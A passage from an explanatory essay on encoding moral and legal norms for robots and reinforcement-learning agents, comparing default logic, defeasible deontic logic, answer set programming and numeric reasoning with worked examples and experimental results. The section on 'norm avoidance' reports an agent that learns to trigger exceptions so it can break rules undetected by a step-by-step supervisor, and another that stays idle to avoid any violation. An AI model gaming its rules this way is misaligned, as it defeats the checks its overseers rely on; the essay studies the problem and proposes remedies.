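A *strong* permission, by contrast, comes from a norm that grants it. Suppose the harbour authority allows delivery robots to cross while maintenance workers in safety harnesses are on the bridge. The default rules described so far only conclude what the agent should do, so they don't express this permission directly. One way to represent it is as an exclusion, *harness* → Out(δ₁), which cancels the robot's reason to wait and so makes crossing permissible in the weak sense.

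This doesn't capture everything a grant might do. If the city later bans robots from the bridge at night, the exclusion has no effect on the new ban, and the robot stays off. Someone with an explicit permission might reasonably think it conflicts with the ban, and that somebody should decide which prevails. Dong questions whether permission should be a "second class citizen" that we define in terms of obligation, and distinguishes weak from explicit permissions within prioritised default theories. The distinction makes little difference at the bridge, where both rules impose duties. It would matter more for a robot working under licences and consents.

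### Reasons that leave a choice

Even a single obligation usually leaves open how to meet it. Bonevac (2019), in *Free choice reasons*, extends theories of defeasible reasoning to cover this, using an example from the medieval philosopher Jean Buridan. If I owe you a penny, I have a reason to give you a penny, but there may be no particular penny that I have a reason to give you rather than the others. In symbols, where A(x) means that I give you penny x,

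O ∃x A(x) does not imply ∃x O A(x).

The left side means that I ought to give you some penny or other, while the right side means that there is a particular penny I ought to give you. Bonevac suggests that this difference may be one way to understand the traditional distinction between imperfect duties, which leave room for choice, and perfect duties, which don't.

Encoding the debt as a separate rule for each penny would be a mistake. Nothing stops me from handing over all the pennies in my pocket, so I could obey all the rules together and would have to. Bonevac makes the same point about Horty's system in general. If a theory contains only the rule A → (B ∨ C), adding A → B and A → C can give it new conclusions.

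The rescue rule leaves this kind of choice too. If the swimmer is to the south-east, the robot may be able to start by going south or east. The swimmer's danger is a reason to rescue them, and either route will do.

Permissions can also leave a choice. If I tell you that you may have tea or coffee, you will assume that you may have whichever you like. Dong traces this *free choice principle* to the logician G. H. von Wright, who took permission to mean freedom to choose among all the alternatives it covers. But "tea or coffee" is weakly permissible as long as one of them is, even if the other is forbidden.

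Simply adding the free choice principle to weak permission would permit actions that should be forbidden. If the robot may wait, then it may "wait or push someone into the water", because this disjunction is weakly permissible whenever waiting is. By the free choice principle, it may then push someone into the water. A designer therefore shouldn't assume that permission for a type of action covers every way of performing it. Rescuing the swimmer may be permissible by one route but not by another that knocks somebody else off the bridge, so the robot has to check the individual steps.

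### From action types to primitive actions

Reasons favour action types, but the robot can only execute primitive actions. Baum and colleagues connect the two by identifying an action type with the sequences of primitive actions that would carry it out from the current state. For an action type φ and a state s, let First(φ, s) be the set of primitive actions that begin at least one such sequence. The robot acts in accordance with φ only if its next action belongs to this set.

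The robot then works out its options in four steps:

1. It looks up First(φ, s) for the conclusion φ of every rule whose premise holds in s.
2. It checks which sets of these rules have no first step in common. For each such set, it adds to the facts W that it cannot do everything those rules require.
3. It finds the proper scenarios and, if there are several, picks one of them, S\*, at random.
4. It keeps only the primitive actions that comply with every rule in S\*.

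The actions that remain are the output of the *shield*, a filter between the robot's reasons and its ordinary decision-making:

Shield(s) = ⋂ First(Conc(δ), s), taken over all rules δ in S\*

If S\* contains no rules, it filters out no actions. The robot's policy can then select any available action, for instance the one that is best for the delivery.

Nair and Horty point out that an agent has to know which options exclude each other before it weighs the reasons for them. Otherwise it might conclude that it ought to do two incompatible things, and then infer from "ought implies can" that it can do both. They cite Richmond Thomason's name for this mistake, "wishful thinking". Sometimes working out which options are compatible itself requires weighing some reasons, such as conflicting evidence about the available transport. The bridge robot avoids that complication because its designers supply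 the sets of first steps for every state. Baum and colleagues leave it to future work for the agent to learn these sets.

The construction also guarantees that the shield always leaves the robot at least one action. If the rules in S\* had no first step in common, W would contain the fact that the robot cannot obey them all. That fact would contradict the rules' combined conclusions, so S\* would not have been a proper scenario.

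Baum and colleagues work through the dilemma for a robot that has learned both rules but no ranking.

| Action type | Possible first steps |
| --- | --- |
| Wait in front of the bridge | North, east, west, idle, pull out |
| Rescue the swimmer | South |
| Both | None |

With no shared first step, the robot still has two proper scenarios, {δ₁} and {δ₂}. If it happens to pick {δ₁}, the shield removes the move south and keeps the other five actions. If it happens to pick {δ₂}, the shield keeps only the move south.

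The robot can move and still comply with the reason to wait. In a version of this example in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, a master's thesis by Lisa Dargasz, the robot goes west because its delivery policy rates that highest among the five remaining actions. This puts it in a better position for the delivery but doesn't help the swimmer.

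### What the random pick adds

On the disjunctive account, the robot must do everything that at least one of the proper scenarios requires, but it may choose which scenario. Its permissible first steps are therefore

⋃ᵢ ⋂ First(Conc(δ), s),

where the intersection covers the rules δ in scenario Sᵢ, and the union covers all the proper scenarios. In the dilemma, this union contains all six primitive actions, since waiting allows five and rescuing allows the sixth. The shield removes at least one of them whichever scenario the robot picks. When it removes the move south, it therefore forbids the start of a rescue that the robot's own reasons permit. It would be wrong for the robot to explain afterwards that it was not allowed to help. It was allowed to, and a random draw went the other way.

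Still, simply replacing the shield with the union would be worse. All six actions would be open to the delivery policy, and the package has to go south, so delivery speed would settle a moral tie. A random draw at least prevents delivery speed from affecting the choice.

Dargasz defends the draw as a way to prevent paralysis, citing the donkey that starves between two equally good piles of hay. Horty also considers an arbitrary choice "sensible", but notes that it is hard to codify as a relation of logical consequence. The same facts and rules can then lead to waiting on one occasion and rescuing on another.

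The bigger problem is that the published algorithm repeats the draw at every time step, so the robot can reverse its decision halfway across the bridge. Suppose that somebody is walking south over the bridge ahead of the robot for the next four steps, and that the swimmer will survive only if the robot keeps moving throughout. A robot already on the bridge, we also assume, complies with the reason to wait by stopping. If the robot draws once and sticks to the result, it reaches the swimmer half the time. If it draws again at each step, it needs four draws in a row to favour rescue, which happens one time in sixteen, or about 6%. In another 44% of cases it starts across the bridge and later stops, so it neither waits in front of the bridge nor saves the swimmer.

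A judge's correction would supply the missing ranking and end the draws, but only after the robot had done something wrong. A better fix is for the robot to remember its choice and keep to it until the morally relevant facts change. The union would need the same fix because it permits all six actions at every step, so a robot could alternate between waiting and rescuing while taking only permitted actions.

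Whether a random draw is appropriate depends on why the rules have no ranking. Bonevac discusses a similar ambiguity in the instruction "buy some teak or mahogany", which can mean whichever you prefer or whichever is in stock. On the first reading you are free to choose, but on the second there may be only one right answer, which you don't know yet. Tossing a coin is reasonable in the case of the twins. But Baum and colleagues describe their robot as one that has *not yet learned* to put rescue first. Its missing ranking represents ignorance rather than a tie, so it should ask someone if there is time.

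### Starting an action without completing it

The shield checks only the next step, so the test for conflict can miss conflicts that arise later. If two action types have no first step in common, and the sets of first steps are complete, the robot can't do both. But two action types can share a first step and still be incompatible. For example, the robot might begin the rescue of either of two swimmers by going south, even though it can reach only one of them in time. The test finds no conflict, so both obligations stand, and the problem appears only when the routes divide.

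Comparing whole sequences would reveal the conflict at the start, but it could take a lot of computation. Six primitive actions allow about 60 million ten-step sequences. Checking whether two particular rescues fit into the available time would often be enough, and a route planner could do that without listing every sequence.

More basically, whether the robot faces a dilemma depends on what should count as the first step of a rescue. Suppose the swimmer is eight steps away and can hold out for twenty. If every sequence that reaches the swimmer in time counts as a rescue, there is no dilemma, because the robot may stay idle while the person crosses the bridge and rescue the swimmer afterwards. Baum and colleagues' example has a dilemma because only the move south counts as starting the rescue. This makes sense if the swimmer has little time left, or if the duty is to rescue people as quickly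 as possible.

Dargasz takes the second view. Her robot has a separate policy for rescues, trained to get people out of the water as fast as it can, and the only action that complies with the duty to rescue is the one that this policy selects:

First(*rescue*, s) = {π_rescue(s)}

This prevents dawdling, at least if the policy is good, but it also removes the free choice that the rescue rule was supposed to leave. Dargasz's simulated worlds can have up to three bridges. Suppose two bridges offer equally fast routes to a swimmer, and somebody is standing on one. If the rescue policy selects the occupied bridge, the robot detects a conflict between rescuing and waiting, although it could satisfy both reasons by taking the other bridge. If it ranks rescue first, it might push the person into the water unnecessarily.

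As a remedy, Dargasz considers counting any action as compliant if its expected performance at the rescue is above some threshold. The robot could then wait briefly, or take the free bridge, and still fulfil its duty. She points out two drawbacks. The threshold is a moral choice, not just a technical setting, so a programmer shouldn't set it. And people who watch the robot stand still may not accept its claim to be carrying out a rescue. I still prefer a threshold to a single compulsory action, because a robot that treats equally good routes as forbidden will find dilemmas where there are none.

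### Enforcing prohibitions and tasks

Filtering out actions is a more natural way to enforce a prohibition than to get the robot to complete a task. Dargasz explains the difference using two concepts from the study of computer programs, where researchers ask what holds over an unending sequence of states.

A *safety property* requires that something bad never happens, such as the robot pushing someone off the bridge. If a sequence violates it, the violation occurs by some point in the sequence, and no continuation can undo it. A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens. Whatever has happened so far, some continuation would still satisfy it.

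Dargasz gets a liveness property at the bridge by supposing that people in the water can't climb out but don't drown. The robot still has a duty to pull them out eventually. If it goes west, it can come back and rescue them later, and the same is true after every further step. A shield that only checks whether each step could begin a rescue might therefore let the robot wander forever. A deadline would solve this. "Pull them out within fifty steps" is a safety property, because it is clear after fifty steps whether the robot has failed. As the deadline approaches, the shield permits only actions that still lead to a rescue in time. But a robot that relies on this may set off at the last moment, and any unexpected obstacle will then make it late.

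Some safety properties, as well as liveness properties, need something other than a shield to enforce them. "Nobody ever drowns" is a safety property, but it can require the robot to abandon its delivery, find a swimmer and carry out a long sequence of actions, whereas "The robot never pushes anyone" requires only that it refrain from certain moves. Dargasz observes that the second property would hold if the robot weren't there, but people might drown because of its absence.

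She therefore divides obligations into moral *constraints* and moral *goals*, and enforces them differently. If the chosen scenario contains only constraints, a shield removes the actions that are too likely to violate them, and the delivery policy chooses from the rest. If the scenario contains a goal, such as a rescue, the policy for that goal takes control and the delivery waits.

Dargasz proves that the action chosen by the rescue policy complies with every other obligation in the same scenario, including any constraints. Suppose the action violated one of these constraints. It is the only action that complies with the rescue, so the rescue and the constraint would have no first step in common. The robot would then have recorded them as incompatible, and they could not both belong to a proper scenario. The proof assumes that the robot correctly identifies which actions are safe.

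Her prototype identifies them rather crudely. A neural network predicts which single action is most likely to push somebody off the bridge. The delivery policy ranks the available actions, and the shield lets through the highest-ranked one other than the action the network predicted. This works as long as at most one action is dangerous at a time. If the robot were on the bridge with one person directly ahead and another directly behind, the shield would block only one of the two dangerous moves. This situation doesn't occur in the worlds she used for her experiments, but it would on a busy footbridge.

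Dargasz also describes an alternative that treats both duties as constraints and limits how many violations of each the robot may cause or allow. With both limits at zero, a dilemma may leave no permissible action, as in the conflict account. Allowing one drowning but no pushing restores some options by ranking the prohibition on pushing above the duty to rescue. Some philosophers would welcome that ranking because they think doing harm is worse than allowing it, while others deny that the difference matters morally. Even if the others are right, a robot that only avoids forbidden actions will not rescue anyone.

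## How does defeasible deontic logic encode the same constraints?

A robot that uses default logic looks for sets of rules it could accept together and may find more than one. In defeasible deontic logic ("deontic" means "concerning obligation and permission"), a prover instead tests each possible obligation separately and arrives at a single set of conclusions. Researchers developed the logic mainly for legal rules, which have many exceptions, and have since used it to constrain game-playing programs and a simulated robot arm.

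### Facts, rules and ranks

In *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012) define a theory as a triple (F, R, >). F is a set of facts, R is a set of rules, and > is a *superiority relation*, which does the job of Horty's priority ordering. The logic has four main forms of rule:

| Form | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| X → Y | Strict rule: Y follows from X without exception |
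| X ⇒ O(Y) | If X, then Y is obligatory, unless something defeats the rule |
| X ⇒ P(Y) | If X, then Y is explicitly permitted, unless something defeats the rule |
| X ⇝ Y | Defeater: X can block an obligation to do the opposite of Y, but creates no obligation to do Y |

A theory for an agent usually combines *regulative* norms, which set out what the agent must, may or must not do, with *constitutive* norms, which define what counts as what. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, gives an example from traffic law, where a driver must not proceed at a red light but may turn right if it is safe. A self-driving car can't apply these regulative norms until it has constitutive ones, such as "turning right counts as proceeding" and "moving within a metre of another object counts as unsafe". Neufeld writes constitutive norms as strict rules.

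### Proving an obligation

The logic registers a conflict only between a statement and its negation. "Wait" and "rescue" are not opposites, so an engineer has to rephrase the robot's duties or add rules connecting them. When the swimmer is beyond the bridge, the simplest way is to write both duties in terms of moving onto the bridge:

- r₁: *bridge* ⇒ O(¬*enter*)
- r₂: *drowning* ⇒ O(*enter*)

A rule is *applicable* if its conditions hold. Ordinary conditions must be among the facts, and conditions about obligations or permissions must already have a proof. Leaving aside obligations that the theory simply lists as facts, the prover derives O(Y) if

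1. no listed fact about obligations or permissions rules it out,
2. at least one applicable rule makes Y obligatory, and
3. every rule for ¬Y is either inapplicable or weaker than some applicable rule for Y.

Suppose rescue ranks higher, so r₂ > r₁. The robot then ought to enter: O(*enter*) is provable because r₂ applies and outranks r₁, the only opposing rule. The proof of O(¬*enter*) fails because r₂ opposes it and no rule for staying off the bridge outranks r₂. Default logic gives the same result.

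Without a ranking, each rule blocks the other and the robot has neither obligation. Governatori and colleagues give a similar example, in which vehicles must stay out of a park but must enter it in an emergency. If the two rules are unranked, entering in an emergency is neither required nor forbidden, so entering and staying out are both weakly permitted.

Default logic is stricter, since on Horty's disjunctive account the robot must either wait or rescue. In defeasible deontic logic, both duties lapse, and the prover can't derive "wait or rescue" because it derives only obligations to do single things. The robot no longer needs a random draw, but nothing in the theory stops it from pushing the person off the bridge, delivering its package and leaving the swimmer to drown. Anyone who uses this logic for a shield should therefore look for unranked conflicts before deployment, or add a rule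 that suspends the delivery when one arises.

The third condition lets rules together defeat their opponents, even when no single rule defeats them all. Suppose the swimmer's danger and a coastguard's order favour entering, while the person on the bridge and a night-time ban count against it. If the danger outranks only the person on the bridge, and the order outranks only the ban, the robot still ought to enter, because a reason for entering outranks each reason against it. Horty's definitions give the same result.

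### Chains of rules

The logic distinguishes what is the case from what ought to be the case, and this helps with some of the puzzles about default logic. In the Order Puzzle, the Captain wants the heating on, the Major wants the window shut, and the Colonel, who outranks both, wants it open whenever the heating is on. An engineer can write the Colonel's order in two ways:

- *heating* ⇒ O(*open*)
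- O(*heating*) ⇒ O(*open*)

In the first version, the Colonel's order doesn't apply until the heating is on, so Corporal O'Reilly at first has to turn on the heating and keep the window shut. Once the heating is on, he has to open the window. In the second, the Captain's order makes the Colonel's order apply at once, so O'Reilly ought to open the window from the start, as in Horty's system. Neither version gives the third answer, that he should leave the heating off, but at least the engineer has to decide what the Colonel meant.

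Defeasible deontic logic also gives the right answer in the example where a paramedic orders you not to rescue a drowning child. We can write the clash between the rescue and your promise to go to dinner as O(*rescue*) ⇒ O(¬*dinner*). The paramedic's order prevents the prover from deriving O(*rescue*), so this rule never applies and you ought to keep your promise. But the result depends on the encoding. If an engineer instead writes *child in danger* ⇒ O(¬*dinner*) and ranks it above the promise, the danger defeats the promise, as it does under Horty's preliminary definition.

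Loops cause fewer problems in defeasible deontic logic than in default logic. In the earlier alarm example, one rule requires the robot to switch on an alarm, and a stronger rule requires the alarm to be off if it is on. If the stronger rule's condition is O(*alarm*), the prover can neither derive nor refute an obligation to switch on the alarm, because each attempt depends on the other. It can still settle unrelated questions, whereas Horty's theory has no extension. If the condition is instead the fact *alarm*, the prover can determine what the robot should do at every moment, but the robot switches the alarm on and off forever.

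### Permissions and defeaters

The prover derives an explicit permission P(Y) if there is an applicable permissive rule for Y and every applicable rule that makes ¬Y obligatory is weaker than some applicable rule for Y. Two permissions never conflict, so a robot can have permission both to enter the bridge and to stay off it.

We can write the harbour authority's permission to cross while workers in harnesses are on the bridge, and the city's later ban at night, as two rules:

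- *harness* ⇒ P(*enter*)
- *night* ⇒ O(¬*enter*)

The permission here opposes every prohibition on entering, whereas an exclusion in Horty's system does not affect the new ban. With no ranking, the prover can derive neither the ban nor the explicit permission, and the robot may enter because nothing forbids it. To keep robots off, the city has to rank its ban above the permission.

A permissive rule or a defeater can block a prohibition without making the prohibited act obligatory. An obligation can also block a prohibition, but Governatori and colleagues show the problem with writing exceptions this way, using a ban on U-turns at traffic lights and a sign that allows them. If the sign creates an obligation that outranks the ban, every driver who sees it has to turn round.

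Defeaters can also represent cancelled reasons, within limits. When a friend has used threats to make you promise to come to dinner, *threat* ⇝ ¬*dinner* removes the obligation to go without forbidding you to go. But a defeater opposes a conclusion, while Horty's exclusion removes one particular rule. Suppose you also freely promised someone else to come to the same dinner. The threats had nothing to do with that second promise, but the defeater still blocks the obligation it creates, unless the second promise outranks the defeater.

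### Duties that arise from a breach

A *contrary-to-duty obligation* tells an agent what to do when it has broken or will break another obligation. In *Dyadic Obligations over Complex Actions as Deontic Constraints in the Situation Calculus*, Claßen and Delgrande give the example of a household robot that ought not to touch a valuable antique vase, but ought to be gentle if it has to move the vase.

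Standard deontic logic can't represent this pair of norms properly. In that logic, if you ought to do something, you ought to do whatever it entails. Moving a vase gently entails moving it, so once the robot ought to move the vase gently, it ought to move the vase, which contradicts the first norm. Treating gentleness as an exception avoids the contradiction but changes the meaning, because moving the vase gently would then be acceptable rather than the less serious of two breaches.

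Governatori and colleagues handle such cases with an operator written ⊗:

*vase* ⇒ O(¬*move* ⊗ *gentle*)

The robot ought not to move the vase, but if it does, it ought to be gentle. The first obligation remains in force after the breach, so a log can record both what the robot should have done and what it should do now. Under the definition, the second duty takes effect if the facts include *move* or don't include ¬*move*. The robot's state description therefore has to record explicitly that it is leaving the vase alone, or the duty to be gentle will apply even though the robot isn't moving the vase.

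The operator also affects what counts as compliance. Suppose a customer must pay an invoice within seven days, or else pay 5% interest, or else 10%. If a single ⊗ rule contains all three options, a customer who pays the 10% has complied with the contract, though not in the preferred way. If each option has a separate rule, the same customer has broken two clauses. A single rule suits late fees, but separate rules are better for telling the bridge robot not to push people into the water and to pull them out if it does. Under a single rule, a robot that pushed someone in and then pulled them out would count as compliant.

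### Answer set programming with penalties

*Answer set programming* is another way to encode norms. A programmer describes the conditions a solution must meet, and a solver searches for *answer sets*, which are sets of statements that meet them. The programmer can also add *weak constraints*, which a solution may violate. Each has a level and a weight, which is the penalty for violating it. The solver minimises the total penalty at the highest level before minimising the penalties at lower levels.

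*Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) encodes norms as weak constraints. The program generates candidate solutions, each specifying which actions are obligatory, which are forbidden and which the agent performs. It rejects any candidate in which an action is both obligatory and forbidden, or in which the agent doesn't perform an obligatory action. Each remaining candidate incurs a penalty for every norm it leaves out.

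For the vase, this takes two weak constraints of equal weight and level:

- a penalty of 1 if moving the vase is not forbidden
- a penalty of 1 if the robot moves the vase and gentleness is not obligatory

Leaving the vase alone carries no penalty at that level, moving it gently carries a penalty of 1, and moving it roughly carries a penalty of 2. If the robot has to move the vase out of a fire, the solver therefore selects the gentle option. But the answer set for that case can't contain the prohibition on moving the vase, because the robot is moving it. The breach appears only as a penalty, so this encoding records it less explicitly than the ⊗ rule does.

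For the bridge, we can give each duty a weak constraint and add a strict constraint that the robot can't both wait and rescue. If the two penalties are equal, there are two kinds of best solution, one in which the robot waits and one in which it rescues, much like the two proper scenarios of default logic. A solution in which the robot does neither has twice the penalty.

| System | Rescue ranked above waiting | No ranking |
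| --- | --- | --- |
| Horty's default logic | Rescue | Two proper scenarios, one requiring each |
| Defeasible deontic logic | Rescue | Neither is required |
| Answer set programming with equal penalties | Rescue, if it has the higher level | Best solutions of two kinds, one requiring each |

Hatschka and colleagues note that their method makes all norms comparable, since every norm has a weight and a level. A programmer therefore can't distinguish duties that are exactly equal from duties that nobody knows how to compare.

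### How long a verdict takes

Defeasible deontic logic takes little computation. Governatori and colleagues report that the time needed grows linearly, so doubling the size of a theory roughly doubles the time. The prover settles statements one by one instead of trying out candidate sets of rules. This method stays fast when rules form chains, unlike the shortcut that works for the bridge robot.

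Answer set programming has no such guarantee. The guesses in Hatschka and colleagues' program leave four consistent combinations for each action, so seven independent actions allow 4⁷ = 16,384 combinations before any norms apply. Solvers are good at skipping most of them. When Hatschka and colleagues filtered the moves of a program playing Pac-Man, the average running time was 6.7 seconds with answer set programming and 10.1 seconds with SPINdle, a standard prover for defeasible deontic logic. For small sets of norms, the quality of the software seems to affect running time more than worst-case complexity does.

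The reasoning may also add little to the total running time. In the robot-arm experiment in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026), a legal decision took 16.6 milliseconds, while planning each action took 12.5 seconds.

### A supervisor for Pac-Man

In 2021, Neufeld and three colleagues connected SPINdle to a reinforcement-learning agent through a *normative supervisor*. At each step, the supervisor translates the state of the game into facts and adds the norms as rules, along with constraints that allow the agent only one action at a time. It then removes the actions that SPINdle proves are forbidden, much as the shield does for the bridge robot. If no permissible action remains, it scores the actions by how much of the norm system they violate and recommends the one that violates the least.

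The agent played Pac-Man, in which eating a frightened ghost earns extra points. "Vegan" norms forbade eating either of the two ghosts, while "vegetarian" norms protected only the blue ghost. Over 1,000 games, the vegan Pac-Man won 90.7% of the time and ate about 0.04 ghosts per game. The vegetarian won 94% and ate 0.79 orange ghosts per game but only 0.01 blue ones. Hatschka and colleagues' version protected ghosts slightly better, but its vegetarian Pac-Man won fewer games (90.6%).

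Neither version protected every ghost, because Pac-Man sometimes got trapped between two frightened ghosts and had to eat one. A ghost could also arrive just as he ate the pellet that frightens ghosts. A supervisor that only checks the next move can't keep the agent out of such situations.

### Training on the prover's verdicts

Neufeld's 2022 paper addresses this by also using the supervisor during training. Whenever the prover derives that an action *a* is forbidden in state *s*, the agent receives a penalty:

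R_N(s, a) = p if the theory for *s* proves O(¬a), and 0 otherwise, where p is negative

The agent learns to predict these penalties separately from its game score and looks for the highest-scoring policy among those with the fewest expected penalties. The size of *p* doesn't affect which policies are most compliant, because doubling it doubles every policy's total penalty and leaves their order unchanged. If a designer instead adds the penalties to the score, the penalties must be weighted heavily enough that gains in score don't outweigh them.

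Neufeld tested this on a small grid with a single ghost, training the agents for 9,000 games and evaluating them on 1,000. The theory required Pac-Man to be benevolent, without an explicit ban on eating ghosts. Constitutive norms established that eating a ghost counts as eating a person, which is not benevolent.

| Training | Supervisor active in the test | Games won | Ghosts eaten per game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
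| Score only | No | 68.5% | 0.851 |
| Score and penalties | No | 82.0% | 0.142 |
| Score only | Yes | 46.6% | 0 |
| Score and penalties | Yes | 86.3% | 0.001 |

Combining the supervisor with training on the penalties worked best. The supervisor alone protected the ghost but made the agent play badly, because it blocked moves the agent's strategy relied on. Neufeld compares this to a car that has to turn back because it detects that a road is private only when it reaches the gate. Training on the penalties lets the agent plan a legal route from the start, but without the supervisor, the trained agent still ate a ghost in roughly one game in seven.

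In a larger maze with two ghosts, the agent had to estimate values from a few features of the game instead of storing one for every state. The version that gave compliance strict priority then stayed at its starting position, where it couldn't violate anything. Another version learned to avoid both ghosts. When Neufeld added permission to eat the blue one, the prover handled the permission correctly, but the agent kept avoiding both because its features didn't distinguish their colours. With separate features for the two ghosts, it ate 0.813 blue ghosts per game and 0.020 orange ones.

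Neufeld also points out that the method fails with contrary-to-duty obligations. Suppose the household robot can leave the vase alone, move it gently or move it roughly. It ought to leave the vase alone and can take only one action, so the prover derives that both ways of moving it are forbidden. This conclusion comes from strict rules and overrides the defeasible duty to be gentle. Both ways of moving the vase incur the same penalty, so the robot has no incentive to be gentle. Neufeld suggests grading the penalties by how much of the norm system an action violates.

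### Learning to exploit an exception

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) extends this line of work. Like Neufeld's agent, Alcaraz's learns separate estimates of future reward and future violations, but the verdicts come from *formal argumentation*, in which arguments attack one another, rather than from defeasible deontic logic.

In the example, each party with an interest in an autonomous taxi's conduct has a model that contributes arguments. A norm forbids stopping on the road. The taxi company's model attacks the norm with the argument that the vehicle is a taxi. The police model may attack that argument with another, that there is a parking space nearby, which restores the norm. The system accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects whatever those arguments attack, and repeats this until nothing changes. If the norm is accepted and the taxi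 has stopped on the road, the taxi receives a violation signal of −1. The method is fast enough for much larger disputes, since a graph with 2,000 arguments and 13,000 attacks took about 6 milliseconds.

After about ten minutes of training (two million steps) in a ten-by-ten grid, the taxi earned 77 of a possible 79 points without a violation. A variant that allowed one expected violation took a short cut across a pavement when this earned more points.

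In one version of the grid, the taxi lost no points for time spent without a passenger. The rules let it exceed the speed limit if it was carrying a passenger and running late in the evening, so it learned to delay the pickup until evening, when it could speed legally. Alcaraz calls this *norm avoidance*. Similarly, if a drowning swimmer lifts the bridge robot's duty to wait, and crossing an occupied bridge speeds up deliveries, the robot may learn to loiter until someone falls in. A supervisor that checks each step against the rules would not catch this, because no single step breaks them.

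To remedy this, Alcaraz has the agent also predict whether its actions will bring an exception into force. The agent counts as responsible for the exception if another available action would have made it less likely. If the agent then ignores the norm, this counts against it even though the exception applies. Alcaraz tested three versions of this on six small decision problems, such as a tram that lingers at a stop so that it is allowed to speed later. An agent that only maximised reward behaved as desired in one of the six, and the three new versions did so in four, five and six. The most successful version needs designers to mark which states achieve the agent's goals, so that it can recognise when the agent had a legitimate purpose in triggering an exception. Six hand-made problems are also a small test, and they don't include agents that create exceptions for each other.

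### A robot arm under encoded laws

Waldner and colleagues applied defeasible deontic logic to a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube across a three-by-three grid. The centre cell is off limits by default. A yellow sign means the arm must first take the cube to a check-in cell. The sign then turns green and the cube may enter the centre, but if the cube has already been in the centre illegally, the sign turns red instead.

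The arm plans with a learned model that predicts the result of each push from camera images. Other learned components extract the cube's position from these predictions and supply the facts for the legal reasoning. The planner then discards any push whose predicted end position is illegal. The Pac-Man supervisor, by contrast, had to work out the consequences of an action from the positions of the ghosts.

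Across 400 runs, the arm obeyed the law 64.7% of the time, 5.9 times as often as an arm that ignored it. It completed its task in 66.2% of runs, while the arm that ignored the law almost always succeeded. An arm that received exact positions from the simulator obeyed in 93% of runs, so most of the violations came from errors in prediction and perception rather than from the logic. Adding a four-centimetre safety margin around the cube raised compliance from 64.7% to 88.7%.

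The rules also cover conflicts in which neither rule outranks the other. When the sign is red, for example, one rule requires the cube to be in the centre and another forbids it. Both options are then permitted, and a further rule requires the arm to stop moving. Stopping is a sensible fallback for the arm, but at the bridge it would amount to ranking the person on the bridge above the swimmer, who would drown.

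A contrary-to-duty rule built with ⊗ requires the arm to move the cube out of the centre if it ends up there. To test this rule, Waldner and colleagues changed the law during the runs, revoking all permissions and ordering the cube back to its starting cell. When the change took effect, the cube was in the centre in 152 runs, and in 114 of these the arm had moved it out by the next step. In the main experiment, however, 68 of the 129 duties to leave the centre arose when the cube wasn't there, so the arm was repairing violations it had not committed.

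Even the compliance figures depend on what counts as a violation, which the encoded rule does not specify. Waldner and colleagues rescored the same runs using only the ban on the centre cell. The arm complied in 65.5% of runs if any part of the cube entering the cell along its path counts as a violation, and in 94.8% if only the cube's midpoint counts.

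## Can several weak reasons outweigh a strong one?

Several weak reasons can't outweigh a strong one in default logic or defeasible deontic logic unless someone adds a rule for the combination. Both systems compare rules one at a time, so a rule that outranks each of the rules it conflicts with prevails, however many there are.

Suppose the delivery company has promised a parcel by midnight, and the robot has to beep while it crosses the bridge, which would wake anyone asleep on the houseboats moored alongside. Three people are asleep. The robot has four rules:

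- δ₀: *promise* → *cross*
- δ₁, δ₂ and δ₃: *sleeper* → ¬*cross*, one for each person

The rule to keep the promise, δ₀, ranks above each of the three rules to let one person sleep. All four rules are triggered, and δ₀ defeats the other three, so the only proper scenario is {δ₀}. Horty's revised definition of defeat gives the same result, because every rule in a defeating set must itself outrank the rule that the set defeats.

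Now give the promise a weight of 5 and each sleeper a weight of 2, and add up each side.

| People asleep | With a ranking | With weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Cross | 5 − 2 = 3, so cross |
| 2 | Cross | 5 − 4 = 1, so cross |
| 3 | Cross | 5 − 6 = −1, so stay |
| 300 | Cross | 5 − 600 = −595, so stay |

Philosophers call the combining of reasons *accrual*. In Nair and Horty's example, Max would skip an inconvenient wedding if only one of his two favourite aunts were going, but would make the trip to see both.

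A ranked system can reproduce this with an extra rule, such as *A, B and C are asleep* → ¬*cross*, ranked above the promise. With ten houseboats, covering every group of three would take 120 such rules. A single rule about "at least three sleepers" could replace them, but counting works only when the reasons are alike. If the reasons against crossing are a sleeper, a nesting swan and a freshly painted handrail, somebody has to rank each combination separately. Nair and Horty also ask how the compound reason relates to its parts. Seeing both aunts seems related to seeing each of them, but they know of no successful account of how to derive the compound's rank from the ranks of its parts.

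### Numeric default logic

Graff (2023), in *A Numeric Default Reasoning System as a Framework for Ethical AI*, replaces Horty's ranking with numbers, and develops the idea further in a doctoral thesis at Utrecht, *Decision-makers without Reasons* (2026). The system is a network with one node for each proposition and one for each default rule. Every node and every connection has a value. The network computes the value of a proposition by adding up its inputs, and the value of a rule by multiplying them:

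V(proposition) = g(Σ V(input) × V(connection))

V(rule) = g(Π V(input) × V(connection))

The designer chooses the function g for each node, for example one that turns any positive total into 1 and anything else into 0. The agent accepts a proposition if its total, before g is applied, exceeds an upper threshold, and accepts the negation if that total falls below a lower one.

In the houseboat case, the node for "the robot ought to cross" receives +5 from the promise and −2 from each sleeper. With both thresholds at zero, three sleepers are enough to keep the robot off the bridge.

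Rules multiply their inputs so that other facts can strengthen, weaken or cancel a reason. Graff calls these facts intensifiers, attenuators and disablers. They are *higher-order* reasons, meaning reasons that bear on other reasons. If one of the sleepers is a nurse who has just worked a double shift, an intensifier of 2 raises that reason from 2 to 4, and two sleepers are now enough (4 + 2 = 6). If the customer says that tomorrow is fine, a disabler multiplies the promise's weight by 0.

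Graff's example is a self-driving car that can either hit two pedestrians who ran a red light or swerve and injure its passenger. In Horty's system, the number of pedestrians supports ranking them first, their traffic violation supports ranking the passenger first, and the car is left with two extensions. In the numeric version, both harms start with a strength of 1. The number of pedestrians reduces the weight of the passenger's injury to 0.8, and the violation reduces the weight of the pedestrians' injuries to 0.4. The total for swerving is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, so the car stays on course. Graff says the rule about the violation is controversial and included only to illustrate the mechanism. With other numbers, the same network would make the car swerve.

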